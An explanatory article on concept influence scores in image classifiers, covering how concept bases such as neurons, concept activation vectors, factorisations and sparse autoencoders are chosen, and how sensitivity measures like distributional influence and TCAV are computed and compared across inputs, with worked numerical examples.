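# Influence scores for concepts in neural classifiers and their use to compare how a model treats different inputs

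## What a concept influence score measures

A concept influence score measures how much one learned pattern inside a neural network, such as "stripes" or "water", affects one of the network's outputs. Researchers compute these scores mostly for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Scoring every concept for one picture gives a list of numbers, called the score vector, which researchers can compare with another picture's vector.

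Comparing concept influence scores between inputs helps show whether a classifier relied on the same concepts for each, which its labels do not reveal. For example, a network may label two pictures "flamingo" because of red feathers in both, or because of feathers in one and the water behind the bird in the other. A network that recognises flamingos by the water is likely to fail on a flamingo in a car park.

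### Layers, activations and logits

A neural classifier computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The first list holds the picture's pixel values. Each position in a later list is a neuron, and its value for a given picture is its activation. At the end, the network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The class with the highest logit becomes the label.

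The final step is simple enough to write out. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, give the logit of class k as

logitₖ(x) = wₖ · a(x) + bₖ

where a(x) is the list of activations in the second-to-last layer for picture x, wₖ is a list of weights for the class, one per neuron, and bₖ is a constant. Suppose that this layer had only three neurons, which respond to feathers, red colour and grass. A picture produces activations of 2, 1 and 3, and the class "flamingo" has weights of 1.5, 2 and 0. Leaving the constant aside, the logit is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 5. Grass has the highest activation of the three and adds nothing to the result. In earlier layers the arithmetic is less transparent, because the activations pass through further nonlinear steps before they reach the logits.

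To study concepts, researchers cut the network at a chosen layer. The layers up to the cut form a function h that turns a picture into activations, and the layers after it form a function g that turns those activations into logits, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Roughly speaking, h computes features and g uses them. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls this division a slice. Researchers are free to choose where to cut, and *E-TCAV* (2026) points out that the two sides need not match the parts that engineers usually label "feature extractor" and "classifier". An influence score describes g, so it is specific to one cut. Moving the cut changes both the available features and the remaining calculation.

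A list of important pixels for one picture has little bearing on the next, because the same concept can appear in countless arrangements of pixels. Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG16, a much-studied image network, with five classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They switched off either pixels or internal neurons in order of influence and recorded how fast the output for the predicted class fell. For neurons, an order averaged over the whole class worked almost as well as one computed for each picture separately, but this was not true for pixels. The result matters for the rest of this report because comparing two pictures requires a list of items that mean the same thing in both.

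### A concept can be present without being used

Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the activations of inputs that show it. The simplest concept is a single neuron. A concept can also be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) represents a picture's activations as a weighted sum of such directions, with each weight giving the strength of one concept. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) instead uses regions of the image that a separate program has labelled "road", "building" or "sky". In each case, the fixed set of concepts is called the concept basis, and there are several ways to find one.

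A concept's activation shows that the concept is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. Describing the network's activations well may well require a "grass" concept, because grass fills much of the picture, but the network may still be able to name the breed without it.

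An experiment by Been Kim and colleagues, which Yeh and colleagues recount, supports the same point using classifiers whose cues were known. Kim's team printed captions such as "cab" or "cucumber" at the bottom of pictures of those objects. By adding varying amounts of noise to the object and the caption, they obtained some classifiers that used only the caption and others that used only the object. They checked which cue each classifier used by showing it one cue without the other. A captioned cab picture contains both cues, so the picture alone doesn't show which one a classifier uses. Fifty people then tried to identify the cue used by each of two classifiers. With heatmaps of important pixels, 52% succeeded, about what guessing would give, but with concept scores they were almost always right.

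Authors use different terms to distinguish between presence and use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call information "represented" if it can be read out of the activations, whether or not later computation uses it. Under the stricter definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept appears and removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. *Use and usability* (2026) separates potential use from actual use.

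In practice, the gap between a concept's presence in a network and the network's use of it is often large. Leino and colleagues built small "expert" classifiers by keeping some of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16 and setting the rest to zero. They chose the neurons either by influence or by average activation. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw pictures, the best expert chosen by influence 71%, and the best chosen by activation 21%. For pelicans the figures were 65%, 95% and 79%. Experts chosen by influence did better in all five classes tested. They could match the full network with as few as 1% of the neurons, whereas those chosen by activation needed at least half. These results cover only five classes and one network, but *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different method. It found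 a correlation of 0.66 between a unit's activation and its importance, but many units had high activation and low importance, so activation is a fair guide to importance on average but a poor one for any particular unit.

The network doesn't need the concept of grass, but a concept that it does need can also go unused. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied why models that give written answers to questions about pictures make errors such as calling a red traffic light green. They trained a probe, a small auxiliary classifier, to detect whether the model's internal activations contained the right object and attribute. On more than 6,000 images, they estimated that this information was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

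A probe can detect a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer, and the bounds hold only under an assumption about how the probe behaves. The study therefore included an intervention that increased the model's attention to the region containing the object. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none. Hu and colleagues also recommend intervening, by removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

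### Three kinds of score, and many names

Influence scores come in three main kinds. A sensitivity score measures how fast the output changes when the concept becomes slightly stronger or weaker. A contribution score is the share of one particular output attributed to the concept, usually measured from a baseline, the reference value that represents the concept's absence. A removal score measures how much the output changes when the concept is removed entirely.

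These measures can rank the same concepts differently. In the flamingo calculation above, red colour has the higher sensitivity, with a weight of 2 against 1.5 for feathers. Feathers make the larger contribution, 3 out of 5 against 2 out of 5, because more of them are present. Removing either concept lowers the logit by exactly its contribution because the last step is simple addition, but this need not hold at an earlier cut. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains the difference between sensitivity and contribution by their units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, like a speed, and contribution in units of output.

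Neither kind of score is an approximation of the other. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model whose equations are known. They used those equations to derive reference values for both kinds of score, and concluded that the families of methods measure different things. The distinction between contribution and removal is less clear. According to *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), many methods that assign contributions are based on the idea of removal.

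The terminology is inconsistent. Leino and colleagues write of "influence", Dreyer and colleagues of "relevance", and Fel and colleagues of "importance". Higgs and colleagues use "attribution" only for contribution scores, in contrast to sensitivity. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for all three kinds and complain that the terminology is fragmented. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) defines a "concept sensitivity score" but describes it as measuring a concept's influence, with a positive value meaning that the concept pushes the prediction towards the class and a negative value meaning that it pushes against it. Readers therefore have to check how a score is calculated, because its name is a weak clue to its meaning.

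"Influence" also has an older, separate meaning in machine learning, which is the effect of training examples on a model. An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training example counted for more or less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three questions about a single output: which parts of the input mattered, which topics or ideas were responsible, and which training data it came from. Concept influence scores answer the second question.

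A concept influence score measures how much a concept affects a classifier's output. It is most likely to be confused with the almost identically named method in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which scores training examples by their effect on how strongly a chosen concept, such as "evil", is active in a language model.

### From scores to comparisons

When a network gives similar outputs for two inputs, that is only weak evidence that it reached them in the same way. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical steering network that gives the same angle for a real road and its simulated copy, but relies less on lane boundaries and road texture in the copy and more on false details in the sky. In the paper's measurements across ten image generators and three driving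 networks, similarity of output was at most weakly and inconsistently related to similarity of the evidence behind it.

Comparing score vectors takes three steps:

1. Choose a concept basis.
2. Compute a score for every concept on every input.
3. Measure how far the resulting vectors agree.

Fel and colleagues observe that all concept-based explanation methods identify concepts and then score their importance. The C-DFF method does both and then compares the scores between two images. It sorts a street scene into 19 labelled concepts and scores each one in the real image and in the simulated one. It then computes an overall distance and the concept shift, which is the difference in score for each concept. A positive shift for "sky" means that sky influences the network more in the simulated image.

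The third step makes sense only if the vectors use the same network, cut, concept basis, kind of score and output. Leino and colleagues show how much the choice of output matters. When they scored one car picture for the class "sports car", the two most influential neurons picked out a wheel and the side of the body. When they scored the same picture with the same network for "sports car" minus "convertible", the top neuron picked out the hard roof.

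Researchers use influence scores to compare a single input with the usual pattern of its class. Dreyer and colleagues summarise that pattern in prototypes, typical score vectors that each represent one common way of predicting the class. In their flamingo example, the picture matches the prototype on feathers, but the network uses red colour less and water more than is typical. Researchers also compare two matched inputs, such as the real road and its simulated copy.

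The remaining kind of comparison is between groups of inputs. Dreyer and colleagues compared whole classes and found that the prototypes of two birds, the brambling and the robin, were 80% similar. Fel and colleagues looked for groups within a class by placing pictures with similar score vectors close together. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures of lemons. The same texture led the network to label an orange as a lemon.

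## How the concepts are chosen

Each entry in a score vector belongs to one concept, so a comparison can only reveal differences in the chosen concepts. Some researchers use the network's neurons as concepts, and others fit directions in activation space to example pictures. Others use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations, and some take labels from a separate program.

### Activations as a sum of concepts

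Most of these methods write a picture's activations at the chosen layer as

a = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ + e

where a is the list of activations and each v is a concept vector, with one number per neuron. Each u is the activation of that concept in this picture. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of a that the concepts do not reproduce. The vectors stay the same from picture to picture, while the u's and the error change.

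Influence scores often use only the u's and drop the error, which can hide a concept that the network relied on. In the flamingo example from the previous section, the activations were 2 for feathers, 1 for red colour and 3 for grass, and the logit was 5. If the basis contains only feathers and grass, the error is (0, 1, 0), which is only 27% as long as a. But the class weight for red is 2, so the error accounts for 2 of the logit's 5 points. A second flamingo picture with the same activations for feathers and grass but no red would get the same score vector, although the network relied on red only in the first.

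Errors in real networks are often larger than in the flamingo example, where the relative error is 0.27. Fel and colleagues tried three ways of finding concepts on three image networks and measured relative errors between 0.54 and 0.84.

One remedy is to score the error separately. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes interpretable basis decomposition, which splits up the weights of a class instead of the activations. The method writes the weights of class t as a sum of concept vectors plus a residual rₜ. Because the logit is the product of weights and activations, each concept and the residual get a share of it. A large residual share suggests that the named concepts explain little of the output.

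In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead changed the network so that it discards the error e and computes its logits from the reconstruction alone. The concepts therefore account for the whole output. Accuracy on ImageNet falls by less than 3%, but the scores describe the altered network, not the original.

### Single neurons and channels

The simplest basis treats each neuron as a concept and requires only the network. The error is zero because the neurons' activations make up all of a. In convolutional networks, a common type of image network, researchers usually use channels as the concepts. A channel applies the same pattern detector at every position in the picture, and averaging its outputs over the positions gives one activation.

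*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) labels neurons by checking how well each neuron's activity lines up with concepts that people had marked in a set of pictures. The labels range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, a property researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A picture of a cat and a picture of a car could get the same score for this neuron, and a comparison would wrongly count that as agreement.

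The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents concepts as overlapping directions and so stores more concepts than it has neurons. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this can work if each concept is rare in the training data, because few concepts are then active at once and the network can identify them from the activations. If this is right, looking at neurons one at a time will miss the concepts.

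Cammarata disputed that explanation in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, blames InceptionV1's muddled late layers on flaws in its architecture. He retrained the network with more modern components but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He had helped discover the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he misread it, because no later neuron reads out that combination. His result supports using neurons as the basis in newer classifiers, but is less helpful for the original InceptionV1, whose late layers are messy whatever the cause.

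The other recent evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that most neurons in one model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

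Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so inputs that look unrelated can have the same effect. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that larger models need more neurons for each word fragment, though those neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

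### Directions fitted to examples

Researchers can define a particular concept with pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, for this purpose. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and random pictures as counterexamples. As few as 30 examples were enough in some of the paper's experiments. The network turns each picture into a vector of activations, a, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by computing w · a + b. Training adjusts w and b to make the result positive for the striped pictures and negative for the others. The CAV is w, the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary where the result is zero.

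The procedure returns a vector for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fit, typically 500 times with different counterexamples, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores (a measure of sensitivity for a whole class) were consistent. Even a consistent vector may not represent exactly what its name suggests. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear.

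A good direction for detecting a concept may also differ from the direction in which the network stores it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding and encoding directions. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and bright light, and another responds only to bright light. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's isolates the stripes, so the decoding direction is (1, −1). But stripes change only the first neuron, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). Moving the activations along (1, −1) to add stripes also lowers the second neuron's activation, which may itself change the output.

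Sometimes no single direction can represent a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, consider a network that separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. They instead mark out a region of activation space, which may consist of several clusters, and count the concept as present when a picture's activation falls inside it. A region is more flexible than a direction, but it cannot serve as one of the v's in the sum above.

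CAVs need one more step to become a basis, because related concepts overlap, as brown hair and black hair do in an example from Kim and colleagues. Measuring each concept separately would count the shared part twice, so *Disentangled Explanations* solves for all the u's together, making the mixture fit the activations as closely as possible. The error contains whatever the analyst did not think to include.

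### Factorising the activations

Other methods find concepts without anyone naming them first. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with all the pictures that a network assigns to one class, whether or not it is right. They cut these into random crops, run the crops through the network and stack the activations into a table A, with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables that make

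‖A − UVᵀ‖²

as small as possible, with no negative numbers in either. The columns of V are the concept vectors and the rows of U give each crop's concept activations. For a new picture, V stays fixed and the method solves only for the u's. It requires activations that are never negative, which many image networks produce anyway.

For the class "chain saw", the concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Including images the network misclassified can also be informative. For example, the network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow. If a concept is hard to understand, the analyst can split it into parts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising them again at an earlier layer.

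Two older techniques solve the same problem under different restrictions. K-means sorts activations into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a concept, so every item gets exactly one. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can therefore miss a concept that hardly varies, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs. Fel and colleagues compared the three on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 pictures each. Their results for the network ResNet50 were:

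| Method | Relative error | Share of u's equal to zero | Instability across subsets of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations most accurately, but its concepts change the most when the set of pictures changes, which is a serious drawback if the concepts are used as fixed units of comparison. Non-negative factorisation is slightly less accurate, but its concepts are much more stable and, unlike K-means, it allows several concepts in one picture.

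### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few concepts at a time. It takes activations from many pictures, with no labels, and has two parts:

- The encoder computes the concept activations, z = σ(E(a − b)).
- The decoder rebuilds the activations from them, â = Dz + b.

E and D are tables of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ sets some of the values to zero. The columns of D are the concept vectors, z holds the u's, and the error is a − â. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the values in z at zero.

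*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to enforce this sparsity. The original version adds a penalty that grows with the sum of the concept activations. TopK keeps the K largest values for each picture and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each concept. There are usually more concepts than neurons, to make room for concepts that overlap in superposition. FaCT uses 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position in the picture.

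### Labels from an outside program

C-DFF uses labelled regions from a segmentation program as its concepts. They are areas of the picture instead of vectors in activation space, so the same list of concepts works for any network and each one already has a name.

The drawback of human-labelled concepts is that they are chosen without reference to the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with parts that people had marked in ImageNet pictures and found that they matched poorly. One concept responded to ships' masts, which nobody had labelled. Another responded to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than the labels covered. Label-based scores also cannot show a change from one cue to another within the same labelled region, for instance from lane markings to tarmac if both count as "road".

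### Shared and class-specific concepts

Comparing inputs from different classes requires a single set of concept vectors shared by all the classes. If a method finds concepts for buses and taxis separately, the third bus concept might be a wheel and the third taxi concept a roof sign, so subtracting one score from the other is meaningless. Matching the two wheel concepts by hand only partly helps, because their vectors were fitted to different pictures and something important for taxis may have no counterpart among the bus concepts.

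Fel and colleagues note that CRAFT and two similar methods, ACE and ICE, repeat the whole search for each class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say the same of Visual Concept Connectome, which traces concepts from layer to layer. This results from the choice of pictures. The mathematics also allows an analyst to factorise pictures of all classes together, although a short list of concepts would then have to cover far more variety. Class-specific concepts are sufficient for inputs that share a predicted class, including the orange that the network took for a lemon.

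Neurons, CAVs, segmentation labels and sparse autoencoders trained on all classes are shared across classes by default. FaCT's analysis of a basketball picture that the network labelled "volleyball" shows the benefit of sharing. Concepts for balls, jerseys, shirts and limbs supported both classes, and of the concepts shown, only one was specific to volleyball and one to basketball. This overlap explains the confusion in a way that a separate list of concepts for each class could not.

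### When one concept becomes two

A learned basis can also divide a single human concept, which researchers call feature splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which may become one learned concept for stripes and another for the belly region. For comparisons, the worst case is a split into alternatives. Suppose that an autoencoder learns "broad stripes" and "narrow stripes" separately, and that the rest of the network treats them identically. Two zebra pictures might then have these scores:

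- broad stripes 4, narrow stripes 0, grass 1
- broad stripes 0, narrow stripes 4, grass 1

If stripes were a single concept, both vectors would be (4, 1), and their cosine similarity would be 1. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Splitting stripes into two concepts leaves the vectors overlapping only on grass, which lowers the similarity to 0.06. Adding the two stripe scores would fix this, but the analyst first has to notice that both concepts represent stripes. Conversely, concepts that often appear together can merge into one, which hides a real difference between inputs.

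### Do learned concepts match human ones?

FaCT's consistency score, the C²-score, measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different pictures. For each picture, it uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to describe the area where the concept is active. It then averages the cosine similarity between pictures, giving more weight to those where the concept is strong, and subtracts the result for a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, against 0.09 for the channels of the same type of network. In a study, 38 volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. This is good evidence that the concepts are coherent, at least when similarity is measured with DINOv2, but a coherent concept may still be only half of a concept that was split in two.

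Klotz and colleagues tested more directly whether learned concepts match human ones. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird with one feature changed, such as a plain breast turned spotted. In synCOCO, an object is removed from a busy scene. They first used ordinary pictures to find up to three learned concepts that best matched each human label. Then they checked whether those concepts switched on or off as they should when the picture changed.

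The matches were well below those of linear classifiers trained directly on the labels, so the activations held information that the autoencoders had not isolated. Larger dictionaries were not reliably better. For TopK autoencoders on bird pictures, the match with labels kept improving up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some apparent matches were probably correlations, where a concept represented something that often accompanies a feature, such as a background. These tests used autoencoders on activations from DINOv2 and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so the results for an ordinary classifier could differ.

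CAVs start from human concepts, but they depend on the pictures used to define those concepts. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built CAVs for 41 concepts from real pictures and again from generated ones, using three image generators and four classifiers. The average cosine similarity between the CAVs built from real pictures and those built from generated ones was 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third. By concept, it ranged from 0.70–0.82 for "guitarist" to 0.16–0.31 for "cast iron".

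At every set size, CAVs from two sets of generated pictures agreed more closely than CAVs from two sets of real pictures. Astolfi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated pictures. Stability alone is therefore a weak test of a CAV's quality, because a stable CAV can still represent its concept poorly. Replacing real pictures with generated ones also changed the concepts' influence scores, so two score vectors are comparable only if they use the same CAVs, not just concepts with the same names.

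## Sensitivity scores

Once the concepts are fixed, the simplest score to compute is sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes with the concept. This is a derivative, and the derivatives for all the neurons in a layer make up the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, so these scores take little computation.

### Distributional influence

Leino and colleagues turned this idea into a general measure called distributional influence. Besides the cut, the analyst chooses a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest. The quantity of interest, q, is the number that the analyst wants to explain, such as the logit for "flamingo". The distribution of interest, P, is the collection of inputs to study, with a weight for each. The influence of neuron j is the derivative of q with respect to that neuron's activation, averaged over P:

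influenceⱼ(q, P) = ∫ ∂q/∂aⱼ(h(x)) · P(x) dx

For n pictures with equal weights, this means computing the derivative for each picture, adding up the results and dividing by n.

Suppose that at an early cut the flamingo logit is 2 × max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 3), where a₁ is the activation for feathers and a₂ the activation for red colour. The logit stays at zero until the activations add up to more than 3, and rises by 2 for each further unit. In a picture where both activations are 1, a slight increase in either doesn't change the logit, so both scores are 0. In a picture where both activations are 2, both scores are 2. If P consists of these two pictures, each neuron has an influence of 1.

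When the distribution contains a single picture, the influence is that picture's own gradient, which an analyst needs to compare two inputs. Averaging over all the flamingo pictures shows which neurons matter to that class, and averaging over a whole dataset shows which matter to the output in general. Averaging can hide an effect, though, because a neuron that scores 2 on half the pictures and −2 on the other half has an influence of zero.

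To find out why a network scored one class higher than another, the analyst uses the difference between their logits as the quantity of interest. The earlier flamingo weights were 1.5 for feathers, 2 for red colour and 0 for grass. If "spoonbill", another pink bird, has weights of 1.5, 1 and 0, the scores for flamingo minus spoonbill are 0, 1 and 0, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Feathers cancel out because they support both classes equally. When Leino and colleagues compared "sports car" with "convertible", the features common to both kinds of car cancelled in the same way, and the hard roof remained as the distinguishing feature.

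At a cut just before the last layer, the derivative of a logit is the class weight, which is the same for every picture, so all pictures have identical score vectors for that class. Sensitivity scores can distinguish between inputs only if some step after the cut is nonlinear, either because the cut is earlier or because the quantity of interest is a probability.

### Why the average derivative?

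Leino and colleagues defended their measure by listing properties that an influence measure should have and proving that no other measure has them all. For the inputs of a network, they proposed three axioms:

- Linear agreement: if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's influence is its weight.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same derivative with respect to an input throughout the distribution of interest, that input has the same influence in both.
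- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their separate influences.

Distributional marginality keeps the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which is unpredictable, out of the score.

The proof starts with a distribution containing just one picture. Let d be the derivative of the output with respect to input i at that picture. The linear function d × xᵢ has the same derivative, and by linear agreement the influence of input i in that function is d. By distributional marginality, its influence in the network must also be d. Every distribution is a mixture of single-picture distributions, so by distribution linearity the influence of input i is the average of its derivative over the distribution.

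Two more axioms extend the result to internal neurons. Under slice invariance, a neuron keeps its score when the analyst cuts the network differently, as long as the neuron and the way the output depends on it stay the same. Under the preprocessing axiom, a neuron that perfectly reconstructs a missing input from the other inputs has the influence the missing input would have had.

The theorem is convincing only if its axioms are, and linear agreement already assumes that influence means sensitivity. Under this axiom, feathers score 1.5 in the flamingo calculation whether their activation is 2 or 200. Kedar Dhamdhere and colleagues preferred a different axiom, completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline. Leino and colleagues replied that it was unclear why influence measures should meet this requirement, since they measure sensitivity and not shares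 of an output. They added that even measures that do assign shares need not meet it, because one of two indices of players' power in cooperative game theory violates completeness. The two groups disagree about which kind of score to compute, which a proof cannot settle.

### The VGG16 experiments

The first tests of the measure, in 2018, used VGG16, a network from 2014. In the deletion test described earlier, the output fell faster when Leino and colleagues removed neurons than when they removed pixels. This is only weak evidence, because a tenth of the neurons and a tenth of the pixels are not equivalent amounts of information. The test does show that the scores can be useful beyond tiny changes, since setting a neuron to zero is a large change and rankings based on derivatives still predicted which neurons mattered. However, the layer was close to the output, with few nonlinear steps after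 it.

For the class experts chosen by influence, the team kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence. The table shows recall, the share of a class's pictures that each classifier recognised.

| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
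| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

No expert gained recall by accepting pictures of other classes. The team chose the number of neurons that gave the highest recall, which favours the experts over the full network, but it did this for both types of expert.

For one class, Leino and colleagues also reported how the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied with the number of neurons used. The full layer of 4,096 neurons scored 0.69. The 16 neurons with the strongest positive influence scored 0.76, and the best combination, 512 neurons with positive influence and 512 with negative influence, scored 0.94.

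### Testing with concept activation vectors

Derivatives also work for directions that mix several neurons. Kim and colleagues used them with concept activation vectors (CAVs), the directions that they fitted to example pictures. If v is a CAV of length 1, the sensitivity of class k to the concept on picture x is

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

where ∇gₖ is the gradient of the class's logit. The length has to be fixed because doubling v would double the score.

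The TCAV score summarises these values for a whole class. It is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive, meaning that a small step along the concept vector raises the logit. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that the CAVs are (0.6, 0.8) for stripes and (0.8, −0.6) for dots, and that a zebra picture has the gradient (2, 1). Its sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and its sensitivity to dots is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. With four more zebras, the results might be:

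| Picture | Stripes | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.46 | −0.54 |

The two concepts have the same TCAV score, although strengthening the dots lowers the zebra logit on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their score uses only the sign of each effect and valued it for being easy to interpret. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a "magnitude" version, the average of S(x), which is the same as distributional influence along a CAV.

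Individual images can be compared by their S(x) values, which form a vector with one score for each CAV. The TCAV score is of little use for this because it counts only whether each image's S(x) is positive.

A random direction is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it, so its expected TCAV score is 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore applied a t-test to the scores from their repeated fits:

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √r)

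where m is the average TCAV score over r fits and s is the standard deviation. Ten fits with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give t = 9.5. This is well above the threshold of about 2.7, which applies if the usual 5% significance level is halved, as theirs was, to allow for multiple tests. An average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives only 0.8, so the analyst would discard the concept. Yeh and colleagues describe the comparison slightly differently, with the scores of CAVs fitted to random pictures in place of the fixed value of 0.5.

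The test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras from one layer of GoogLeNet, another image network. But a statistically significant effect may still be tiny or rare. For example, 500 fits with an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give t = 4.5 when tested against 0.5.

There is some good evidence that TCAV works. In the experiment with captioned pictures, the scores closely matched the cues the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

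### Noisy votes

Counting signs makes TCAV scores unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. The variance of S(x) falls at the same rate, but in most experiments the variance of the TCAV score levelled off. The likely cause is pictures with S(x) close to zero, where even a small error in the CAV can flip the sign. The paper recommends splitting the counterexamples into several groups, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores.

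Schnoor, Said and colleagues (*α-TCAV*, 2026) dispute this advice because smaller groups make each CAV noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. They fit a single CAV to all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(S(x)/τ), where τ is the standard error of S(x) for that picture and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.2, sensitivities of 2, 0.2 and 0 count as 1.00, 0.84 and 0.50. Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed errors, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A less steep version of the curve gives the same expected score as averaging over groups, with equal or lower variance.

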